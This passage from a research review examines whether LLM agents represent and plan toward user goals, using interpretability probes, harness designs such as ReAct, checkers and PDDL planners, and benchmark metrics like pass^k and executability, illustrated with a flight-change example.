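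The map was coarse. The probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it placed walls poorly. But its best estimate of the goal's or the agent's position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

A coarse map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. In this invented example, A is the agent, G the goal and # a wall:

```
    True grid                Decoded map

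  # # # # # # #            # # # # # # #
  # _ _ _ G _ #            # _ _ _ G _ #
  # _ # # # # #            # _ # # # _ #
  # _ _ A _ _ #            # _ _ A _ _ #
  # _ _ _ _ _ #            # _ _ _ _ _ #
  # _ _ _ _ _ #            # _ _ _ _ _ #
  # # # # # # #            # # # # # # #
```

The decoded map is missing one piece of wall, which leaves a gap on the right and puts the goal five moves away. On the true grid, the only way to the goal is around the left side, which takes seven moves. Moving right is therefore a mistake on the true grid, even though it is the best move on the decoded map. Similarly, the flight agent that misread the change fee as 75 dollars issued a refund that made sense given the number it had recorded.

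On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how high it would be with an unrelated map. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so a wrong map could make a bad move look good by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one direction is right, the share fell to 37.4%.

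Other evidence suggests that the agent doesn't act on exactly the decoded map. If it did, the decoded map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but about 87% of its moves were right on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The researchers think that part of the problem is having to pick a single cell for a blurred goal. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did account for more moves than the true grid, but allowing more positions also gives any move more chances to count as right.

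### Reading the agent's next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations at one moment. It had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't make a sensible-looking route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. These are the results for the best decoder:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
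| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

The activations held more information about the longer route before reasoning and more about the next move after it. The decoded map also became less accurate after reasoning, with the share of correct cells falling from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the grid's layout to choosing a move.

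Even the better result for the next move is modest, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. For the five-move result, random guessing would score 0.1%, but a decoder that had only learned to repeat moves would also beat that, because routes often continue in the same direction. The decoder might also have worked out a route itself from the map in the activations. However, a larger decoder, which should have been better at finding routes, did no better overall.

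To test whether the agent used the information they had read from its activations, the researchers took pairs of size 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and so had different best moves. They copied activations from one run into the other. When they did this at a single layer, the agent never changed its move in 456 attempts. When they copied activations at all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer, the agent always changed its move. In 144 control cases where both grids had the same best move, copying activations did not change the agent's move.

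Patching every layer at the grid's tokens replaces nearly everything the model has computed about the grid, which is almost the same as giving it a different grid. The result shows that the grid affects the agent's moves, which was already clear from its behaviour, but not that the agent used the map or route the probes found. The failure of single-layer patching doesn't rule out that use, because other layers still held the original information and the model could look back at the grid's description.

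These results all come from one fairly small model that could see the whole grid. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, even GPT-5.1-Thinking doubled back needlessly and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. The flight agent also sees only part of its environment.

### Inside agents that call tools

The causal evidence from tool use is better for single decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes predicted very well whether the models would call a tool, before the models had written any reasoning. The researchers then steered the models toward or away from calling one. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the reasoning models' decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false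 task reversed no decisions.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100, then did so. The researchers had found something that controls whether the model calls a tool, but it clearly didn't represent what the user wanted.

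*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a similar internal direction by changing one verb in a request. The models called a tool when the verb was "write" and answered directly when it was "discuss". The direction was necessary and sufficient for the decision, and it also worked in longer conversations from τ²-Bench, the benchmark with the airline customers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes could detect whether a task required a tool even when the model then made the wrong choice, much as Cheng, Fan and colleagues found with small models.

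There is little evidence about whole sequences of tool calls. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode which calls depend on which. Decoding these dependencies is close to reading a plan, but they come from the tools, like the arrows in Gao and colleagues' graphs, and not from what a particular customer wants.

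*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied agents that stated a plan before acting in 80 simulated household tasks. The trace of the planning exchange in their activations was about four times weaker at the second action than at the first. An agent could still follow the plan by rereading it, but it doesn't seem to keep a strong internal copy from one action to the next. No published experiment seems to have found a user's goal inside a tool-using agent and changed it to redirect a whole series of calls.

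### What would count as finding a goal

For the flight agent, such an experiment could look for a representation of the customer's limit and change it from 100 to 150 dollars, leaving the text alone. If the representation works as part of a goal, the patch should change the agent's choice only when the price falls between the two limits:

| Extra cost of the Friday seat | Limit left at 100 | Limit patched to 150 |
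|---|---|---|
| 85 dollars | Change the flight | Change the flight |
| 135 dollars | Refund | Change the flight |
| 180 dollars | Refund | Refund |

A patch that only made the agent more willing to change flights would probably affect the last row too. But the pattern in the table isn't enough to show that the patch changed the price the agent will accept, because the agent would make the same choices if the patch made it believe that every seat cost 50 dollars less than it did. To check for this, the experimenter should ask a separate copy of the patched agent what the seat costs. If the copy still answers 135 dollars and the agent goes ahead with the change, the patch has altered the price the agent accepts rather than its belief about what the seat costs.

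The patch should also affect the steps leading to the outcome, as Hanna and Ameisen require of plans in text. If the experimenter patches in the goal of a customer who just wants to cancel, the agent should skip the search for Friday flights. If the Friday seat sells out while the limit is patched to 150, the agent should look for another one under 150 dollars. A patch that changes only one tool call would fail these tests.

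The same representation should work across situations to meet Friedman and Duede's objection. The experimenter could take it from a conversation in which the customer worded the limit differently, or from a request to change a train ticket. The patch must also be narrower than the one that worked in the grid world, because replacing everything the model has computed about the request would be almost the same as sending a new request.

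An agent that passed these tests would understand its goal in the sense that requires an internal representation to steer its actions. It would also have an implicit intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition. If every patch failed, the goal might still be spread across many layers, or the agent might work it out again from the customer's message before each call. The experimenter could test the second possibility by blocking the model's access to that message after the first call, as long as nothing later in the record repeated the limit.

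## Is the planning done by the model or by the program around it?

If the flight agent searches for Friday seats before it cancels anything, the model may have worked out that order, or a programmer may have built it into the harness. The true state of the bookings is always in the airline's database. Agent designs differ in where the agent keeps its own record of that state, where it keeps the goal and the plan, and what picks the next tool call.

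| Design | Goal | Plan | Record of the state | What picks the next call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and acting in turn | Model's input | Model's notes, if it writes any | Model's input | The model |
| Plan first, then execute | Planner's input | List in the harness | Results of earlier steps | The list |
| Dependency graph | Planner's input | Graph in the harness | Stored result of each call | Scheduling code |
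| Search over steps | Input to each proposal | Tree in the harness | One record per branch | Search code, using the model's scores |
| Model and checker | Prompt and checker's tests | Model's latest proposal | Data given to both | The approved plan |
| Translation to a planner | Formal problem file | Planner's output | Formal problem file | The planner's output |

### Deciding one step at a time

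Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced a design that several agent frameworks later adopted. At each step the model may write either an action or a "thought". A thought changes nothing in the environment. The harness just adds it to the model's input, so the model can read its own remark at the next step. The flight request might go like this:

| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
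| I need the route and the price paid | Look up the booking | SFO to JFK, 310 dollars, fee 25 |
| Now I need Friday's cheapest fare | Search Friday flights | 370 dollars |
| 60 plus 25 is 85, which is under 100 | Ask the customer to confirm | The customer agrees |
| I can make the change | Change the flight | Confirmed |

The harness contains no plan here. The model may write one as a thought, but nothing forces it to follow that plan.

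In the original tests, the thoughts helped only a little with questions of fact. PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, correctly answered 25.7% of a set of multi-step Wikipedia questions without them and 27.4% with them. Its accuracy on a fact-checking task rose from 58.9% to 60.9%. The thoughts helped much more on tasks that required a series of actions. The best success rate on AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, rose from about 45% to 71%, and the success rate on a simulated shopping site rose from about 30% to about 40%.

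The prompts also contained complete solutions written by people, with thoughts and actions in a sensible order. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) retested the method on AlfWorld and attributed its success there to how closely these examples resembled the new task, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. If an agent's prompt includes a worked example of changing a flight, the agent could copy the order of the tool calls from it. The author of the prompt would then have done much of the planning.

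### Writing the plan before acting

Another design has one model write the whole plan and a second model carry it out. In *PEARL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with 7 billion parameters to list subtasks, each with a tool. If the reference plan has *m* steps, the planner earns a reward of 1/*m* for each position where its tool matches the one in the reference plan. The executor then receives the original question, the current subtask and the results so far.

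On ToolHop, a set of 995 questions that need about four calls each, the combination answered 56.5% correctly. When the researchers gave the planner's lists to other models, GPT-4o rose from 49.0% to 55.5% and Qwen2.5-72B from 45.5% to 51.0%, so better plans evidently helped models that could already make the calls. Testing GPT-4o with a list it had written itself would help separate the quality of the plan from the benefit of having any plan.

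A fixed list suits the flight request badly, because the right calls depend on Friday's fare.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, replace the list with a dependency graph. If the customer had mentioned the route, the planner could write:

```
$1 = look_up_booking("K7Q2MD")
$2 = search_flights("SFO", "JFK", "Friday")
$3 = extra_cost($1, $2)
```

The names $1 and $2 are placeholders for results that don't exist yet. Ordinary scheduling code, not a model, runs the first two calls at the same time because they don't depend on each other. Once both have finished, it puts their results into the third call. For a simple branch, the program can prepare both paths in advance and choose between them when the result arrives. For complicated cases, the results go back to the planner, which writes a new graph.

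This system, LLMCompiler, was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct and up to about 9% more accurate with 2023 models. ReAct agents often repeated a call or stopped after a partial result, and both errors are less likely when code schedules the calls from a graph. If the planner writes "ask about the change if $3 is at most 100, otherwise ask about cancelling", code applies the customer's limit, but the model still has to write the correct number and comparison.

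### Trying several steps before choosing one

In search-based agents, the model proposes several next steps and scores them. A program keeps the promising ones and returns to an earlier point when a branch fails. The best-known version is Tree of Thoughts, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes as replacing a single chain of reasoning with a tree.

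After the lookup, the flight agent might consider searching for seats and asking about a refund. It can't explore the refund option by cancelling, because it couldn't undo the cancellation. Xu and colleagues mention ARTIS, a system that tries risky actions in an internal simulator before committing to any.

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), search didn't help GPT-4 with planning tasks. GPT-4 found working plans for 30% of Blocksworld tasks without the search method Tree of Thoughts and 5% with it. The limit of 200 seconds per task probably hurt Tree of Thoughts, which has to consult the model at every branch. Kambhampati and colleagues also object that the tree is mainly a way of generating varied prompts, which its designers set up separately for each type of problem.

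Newer models do some of this searching in their own text. According to Qi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to check its work and backtrack, without a program telling it when to do so. Another method, CPO, trains a model to prefer the better steps from a tree search over the worse ones, so that it can later do about as well without the search.

### Letting a checker reject bad plans

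Kambhampati's group wants a separate program to check the plans that a model proposes. In the group's LLM-Modulo design, the process goes as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the problem and asks for a complete plan.
2. One checker tests the plan's format, and others test whether it breaks any constraints.
3. If a checker objects, a controller combines the objections and sends them back to the model.
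4. The loop ends when every checker approves or the rounds run out.

If the model proposes to cancel booking K7Q2MD, a checker with access to the fares can calculate that Friday costs 85 dollars extra and reject the plan. Nothing has happened to the booking yet, so the mistake is harmless.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four kinds of scheduling problem, with up to ten rounds. The prompts already contained the necessary data, so the models didn't have to call tools.

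| Valid solutions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Order of cities on a trip | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a meeting time | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

These models date from 2024, but the way the work was split between the model and the program is still informative. The loop returned only plans that had passed the checkers. But the checkers couldn't ensure that the model found such a plan, and three quarters of the itinerary requests ended without one.

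An older result separates the model's contribution from the program's more clearly. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4, with feedback from a plan checker, solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the names were disguised. The checker doesn't depend on what names mean, so it worked equally well in both cases. The difference must come from the model's proposals or from its use of the feedback.

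A checker can also make a weak model look like a strong planner. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that in one domain, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with up to 50 rounds of checking, at a total cost of $2.48.

### Handing the problem to a symbolic planner

The last design leaves the ordering of actions to a conventional planner, which needs the problem in a formal language. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Once the agent has the fares and the customer's consent, the main part of a problem file for the flight request could be:

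```
(:objects k7q2md - booking   friday-0830 - flight)
(:init    (active k7q2md)
          (seat-free friday-0830)
          (agreed-to-change k7q2md))
(:goal    (booked-on k7q2md friday-0830))
```

The 100-dollar limit doesn't appear in this file. Many classical planners don't handle numerical quantities, so the model has already done the arithmetic and used the result to choose the goal. If the fare had been 420 dollars, the goal should have been a refund. The planner would find a correct plan for either goal.

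In Liu and colleagues' system, a human expert writes the domain file, and GPT-4 writes only the problem file, after seeing one example. A planner then solves the problem, and GPT-4 translates the plan into ordinary language. On 20 Blocksworld tasks, 90% of the plans worked, compared with 30% when GPT-4 planned by itself. Without the example, the system solved no tasks in any of the seven domains.

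That failure was less serious than it sounds, because it was partly a matter of vocabulary. In one case, GPT-4 wrote "empty" where the planner expected "arm-empty". But it also omitted the fact that one of the blocks was on the table, which no planner could have recovered from the file.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, remove the human expert. A language model turns the request into a structured description and then writes both PDDL files. A planner attempts the problem, a validator reports errors, and the model chooses among specialized prompts that repair the syntax, check the timing or look for missing constraints. This can happen up to four times. The results, which include models from 2026, are averages over three runs of 50 problems:

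| Success rate | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Meeting times | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting friends | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
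| City trips | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the first four tasks but made no difference to Gemini's. Without help, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on those tasks while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, so the way the researchers ran GPT-5.4 may have lowered its scores. A language model graded the answers, and regrading the same answers changed some scores by as much as 12 points.

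Translation can make things worse as well. On hard Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself but only 20% through the planner.

### If a solver guarantees the plan, what is left to understand?

A solver guarantees only that its plan reaches the goal in the file. Suppose the Friday fare is 400 dollars, which is 90 more than the customer's current fare. With the 25-dollar fee, the move costs 115, which is over the customer's limit of "at most 100 dollars more". A model that leaves out the fee will write a goal that puts the customer on the Friday flight, and the planner will achieve that goal. On this view, the understanding lies in translating the request into a goal, because only that step determines what the customer meant by the limit.

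In La Malfa and colleagues' study, the reference answers for city trips count a travel day as a day in both cities, but the GPT-5 models they examined counted it only in the city of departure. A planner can't correct how a model counts days, and GPT-5.4 did no better on these trips with a planner than without one.

But translating a request doesn't always require understanding it. If an airline's website had a box labelled "maximum extra cost", a few lines of code could copy the number into the problem file, and nobody would say that the code understood the customer. A model's translation is better evidence of understanding when the request doesn't fit a form, for example if the customer writes "I've got a hundred to play with, fees included." Even then, it mainly shows that the model can restate the goal precisely. In this design, the planner chooses actions for their consequences, which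 is a further ability.

One could reply that the whole system is the planner. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count stored goals and plans as part of the agent, and it would be odd to include a text file but leave out a solver. Qi and colleagues define an agent as a combination of reasoning, planning, memory and tools, without requiring the same component to do all four. Treating the whole system as the planner is a sensible way to describe what an airline buys, but it doesn't help determine whether the model would still respect the limit if the airline replaced the solver.

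A third position is that the designers deserve the credit. In Liu and colleagues' work, an expert wrote down what every action requires and changes. Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' scoring code as their checkers, so the benchmarks' designers had already defined a good plan. An airline programmer who writes the rule "never cancel before comparing the fares" has anticipated the dead end for the agent.

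However, the designers' share of the work seems to be shrinking. La Malfa and colleagues' models write the action rules themselves. When Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the checkers, its versions worked as well as the existing ones after small corrections. Designers also don't know the details of a request in advance, such as that a customer will pay 100 dollars but not 150. Even an agent with hand-written rules and a perfect solver needs something to connect those rules to the particular request, and usually only the model can do that.

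### The same model in different harnesses

Changing the harness can change an agent's results considerably, even when the model stays the same. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 real software bugs, with two runs for each combination.

| Bugs fixed | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
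|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance of such scores splits into three parts:

Var(score) = Var(model averages) + Var(harness averages) + interaction

For these nine scores, about 3% of the variance comes from the models, 88% from the harnesses and 9% from the interaction between them, which includes chance. The researchers chose the models for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so the models' share was bound to be small. It would be much larger with one strong model and one weak one.

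The full harness also did no planning. It compressed the record, retried failed calls, checked the model's output, detected loops and returned to saved states after errors. These functions help an agent carry out whatever plan it has, so a large effect from the harness doesn't mean that the harness did the planning.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing planning itself. The researchers added one component at a time to a minimal harness and had two models recreate 200 existing programs from scratch. Better file tools raised the scores by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents with roles designed for this type of task raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Compressing the record lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because the models lost details they needed later.

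The planning component was a to-do list of up to ten items, with reminders when the model hadn't updated it for a while. It brought only small gains. The model wrote the list itself, so these gains came from a memory aid, not from planning by the program around it.

### Do current models need a planning module?

Fixed procedures used to help a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares published results on the same kind of software bugs. GPT-4o fixed 23.2% of the bugs with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its next step, and 38.8% with Agentless, whose designers set the same sequence of locating, repairing and testing for every bug. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, results ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across different programs around the model, and a minimal loop reached 76.8%.

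Minimal loops also work on newer, harder tasks. *RIFT* (2026) has agents write code that reconstructs interactive worlds in physics simulators. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.5 with only a command line and its full record, and it did not perform drastically worse than in its usual harness. A minimal loop has no separate planner, so any planning must happen in the model's text or activations.

Elaborate harnesses can still be useful. Hu and colleagues found that a full commercial-style harness helped strong models most on large, open-ended projects, while its advantage on bug fixing shrank from about 6 points for an older Qwen model to 2.7 for the newest. They ran all models without extended reasoning, a setting where one might expect a to-do list to help most. Huang and colleagues also found little improvement from a harness that let open models keep notes on the states they had visited.

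The best current models can often manage without a planning module, but some models and tasks still benefit from one. Even if an airline's model handles 99% of cancellations correctly and needs little help with planning, a program that blocks the other 1% is still worth having.

### Which ablations would assign the credit

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how performance changes. *HarnessForge* (2026) adapts both the harness and the model to a task. Its performance on ToolHop fell by 6.15% without the harness changes and by 2.56% without the model changes. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), removing a stored graph of workflow steps lowered the average score from 83.1 to 79.5, and removing the memory lowered it to 77.3.

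There is no single correct way to divide the credit for such scores between the model and the checkers. On full travel itineraries, GPT-4o solved 23.9% with the checkers and 8.3% without them, so removing the checkers lowers the score by 15.6 points. Removing GPT-4o would lower it by all 23.9, because the checkers can't propose anything. The two drops add up to 39.5 points, more than the system scored, because some successes need both parts.

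It is more useful to ask which part supplied a particular piece of the solution. For the flight agent, an experimenter could make these changes one at a time:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Delete the written procedure and keep the four tools | Whether the model can find the order by itself |
| Keep the harness and put in a much weaker model | Whether the harness is enough by itself |
| Give the executor a plan that cancels first | Whether the executor compares the plan with the goal |
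| Have the checker answer "no" without giving reasons | Whether the checker is supplying the corrections |
| Replace the model's PDDL problem file with a correct one | How many failures come from the translation |

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, because part of a harness may help one model but hinder another. The third change is particularly informative about the goal. If the executor refuses to cancel because Friday costs only 85 dollars extra, it has used the customer's condition, even though another component wrote the plan.

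In the design with a symbolic planner, the experimenter can also read the goal directly in the problem file. If a Friday seat costs 135 dollars extra, the goal in the file should be a refund when the customer's limit is 100 dollars and the Friday flight when it is 150. If the file is correct in both cases and the booking still goes wrong, the error is in the action rules, the planner or the code that carries out the plan.

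## Does finishing the task show that the agent planned for the goal?

Suppose the cheapest Friday seat costs 85 dollars extra, and the flight agent books the customer on that flight. Most tests would count this as a success, but an agent that moves every customer to Friday, whatever the cost, would have made the same booking. How much a success shows about the agent's planning therefore depends on what the test checked and what else could have led to the same result.

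### What different scores check

The simplest method is to compare the agent's calls with correct ones. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of tests, checks the function name and arguments of single calls against accepted answers. Its third version added longer conversations, in which the calls run on simulated systems and the scorer also checks their effects.

τ-bench and its successors mainly compare the final database with the one that a reference list of actions would produce. ToolSandbox, another benchmark with simulated users, checks milestones, which are conditions that must hold at some point in the run or at its end. It also checks for states and events that must never occur. Other tests have a language model or a person read the whole trajectory. One of these, TRACE, has a model judge whether the agent was efficient, invented information or adapted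 to problems, as Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prefix Executability*.

These methods would give different results for the following runs. In each run, the Friday seat costs an extra 85 dollars. The reference list contains only tool calls, the airline's software doesn't check for consent, and the test's author has listed a change without consent as a forbidden event.

| What the agent does | Matches reference calls | Right final database | Milestones met, nothing forbidden | No rejected calls |
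|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up, searches, asks, changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same but searches twice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up, searches, changes without asking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tries an invented flight number, then does everything correctly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes the same calls as in the first row, but ignores the price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Matching calls penalizes a harmless second search but doesn't detect when the agent fails to ask the customer a question it should have asked. Comparing databases allows the extra search because it accepts any route to the right final state, but that includes routes the customer would object to. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes unless the test also checks what it told the customer.

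Milestones can catch the missing question only if the test's author thought to check for it. A judge who reads the whole record can notice problems that nobody listed beforehand, but the verdict then depends on the judge.

The agent in the last row passes every check, and even a careful judge would find nothing wrong with its run.

### Succeeding every time

An airline needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every day. τ-bench introduced a score for this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent tries at a task. If the agent succeeds on each try with probability *p*,

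pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* tries, while pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, pass^8 is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 and pass@8 is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 0.99999. Pass@k suits problems where someone can check the answers and keep a good one. Pass^k is more relevant for bookings, which take effect immediately.

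Testers don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and compute the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries out of *n*. With six successes in eight tries, the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or about 0.21.

The benchmark's score is an average over all its tasks, and it depends on how the failures are distributed among them. Two agents can both average 80% on a single try and still have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.17, while one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.80.

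Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report results between these extremes in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran each of three models four times on every airline and retail task in τ-bench. The last column below shows what pass^4 would be if every task had the same success rate.

| | Success on one try | Pass^4 | Pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
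| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

All three models solved some tasks every time and failed others much more often than chance would explain. An agent that fails a task occasionally has probably had a lapse, but if it fails the same task every time, it may have misread the request or lack a skill, or the task itself may be faulty.

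However, a high pass^k shows that an agent succeeds reliably but doesn't show that the goal guides it. The tries all use the same request and the same facts, so an agent with a fixed routine can succeed in every one. The agent that moves everyone to Friday would have a perfect pass^8 on a task where Friday is affordable.

### Runs without an invalid call

Rezaeian and colleagues examined the tool calls that lead up to a success. They count a call as executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any values taken from earlier results are present and current, the call's preconditions hold, and the benchmark's own software accepts it. A fixed program, rather than a language model, checks these conditions, and it accepts any sequence that works.

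For a run with *T* tool calls, the first-error depth is

FED = the position of the first invalid call, or *T* + 1 if there is none

Suppose the flight agent makes four calls and the airline's system rejects the third because the flight number doesn't exist. The first-error depth is 3. If all four calls had worked, it would be 5.

The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs in which every call was executable. Rezaeian and colleagues also average (FED − 1)/*T*, the fraction of each run that came before the first invalid call. The run with the rejected third call counts as 2/4, or 0.5, in this average but as 0 in the executability rate.

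They tested three models on 564 tasks, of which 200 came from BFCL, 200 from ToolSandbox, and 164 from the airline and retail parts of τ³-bench, the latest version of τ-bench. Each model worked in four kinds of agent:

- **ReAct** chooses one step at a time.
- **Prompt Planning** writes a plan first, but nothing makes it follow the plan.
- **Plan-Conditioned ReAct** receives its plan as an instruction to follow, although nobody has checked it.
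- **Dual-Loop** has a language model check the plan first. The checker looks for missing tools, wrong arguments, unmet preconditions and values that won't be available yet. The planner then revises the plan, and the process stops after at most five versions.

The last two use the same executor, so comparing them shows what the check and the extra computation add. In the BFCL results table, the first number is the share of runs without an invalid call and the second is the share that succeeded.

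| BFCL | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69% / 61% | 62% / 52% | 37% / 27% |
| Prompt Planning | 78% / 78% | 79% / 77% | 60% / 56% |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 47% / 94% | 35% / 93% | 5% / 74% |
| Dual-Loop | 94% / 94% | 96% / 96% | 88% / 79% |

With GPT-5.4, the agents with checked and unchecked plans succeeded equally often, so their success rates don't show that the unchecked plan led to an invalid call in more than half of the runs.

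The results for Llama-4 are more extreme. Of the 200 runs with an unchecked plan, only 10 had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 succeeded after an invalid call. So 138 of the 148 successes, or 93%, came after the agent had tried something that couldn't work. Rezaeian and colleagues split the success rate accordingly:

success = *q* · *s* + (1 − *q*) · *r*

where *q* is the share of runs without an invalid call, *s* is the success rate in those runs, and *r* is the success rate in the others. For Llama-4, this gives 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.726 ≈ 0.74.

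The ReAct agents rarely recovered from invalid calls. With GPT-5.4, none of the 61 ReAct runs with an invalid call succeeded, while 88% of the 106 such runs with an unchecked plan did. The timing of the errors may partly explain this difference. The reported averages imply that, in runs with an invalid call, the first one came about 13% of the way through with an unchecked plan, but 45% of the way through with ReAct. A plan written before the agent has looked anything up may well contain guessed values, and an executor told to follow the plan will try them straight away. The flight agent could start by requesting a flight number that the planner invented, get an error, and then run the search it should have started with. Later errors may be harder to repair, or may occur because the agent is already confused.

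On ToolSandbox, checking the plan raised the share of GPT-5.4 runs with no invalid calls from 48% to 94%. The success rate went from 69% to 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Valid calls toward the wrong result

The benefit of checking plans didn't carry over consistently to τ³-bench, where the agent must talk to a simulated customer and follow a written policy. The numbers in this table have the same meaning as before.

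| τ³-bench, airline and retail | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 95% / 43% | 84% / 46% | 52% / 18% |
| Prompt Planning | 94% / 46% | 82% / 51% | 55% / 18% |
| Plan-Conditioned ReAct | 93% / 51% | 79% / 49% | 60% / 18% |
| Dual-Loop | 93% / 46% | 81% / 45% | 51% / 14% |

With GPT-5.4, the ReAct agent made no invalid calls in 155 of its 164 runs, so a check could have prevented very few. More than half of those 155 runs still failed. The run in which the flight agent cancelled before comparing fares would also have counted as fully executable if the agent had stopped right after cancelling.

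Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run can still go against what the user intended. Their checker receives the user's goal, but its checklist covers the tools' requirements. A plan that cancels an active booking with the customer's consent meets those requirements.

The researchers suggest that early plans on τ³-bench can also become outdated as the customer replies and the database changes. A further experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They kept the first plan for each task the same and varied only how the agent checked it. The most thorough check, with GPT-5.4 as the checker and up to five versions of the plan, made no detectable difference to validity or success, and it added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task.

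In another version of this experiment, the executor received a message that its plan had passed a check, though no check had taken place. Its success rate was 7.3 points lower than with the same plan and no message (interval 1.2 to 14.0). The executor may have trusted the plan more and the customer's replies less. Each task was run only once, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that an agent's beliefs about its plan can affect how well it serves the goal.

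### Does recovery show that the agent grasps the goal?

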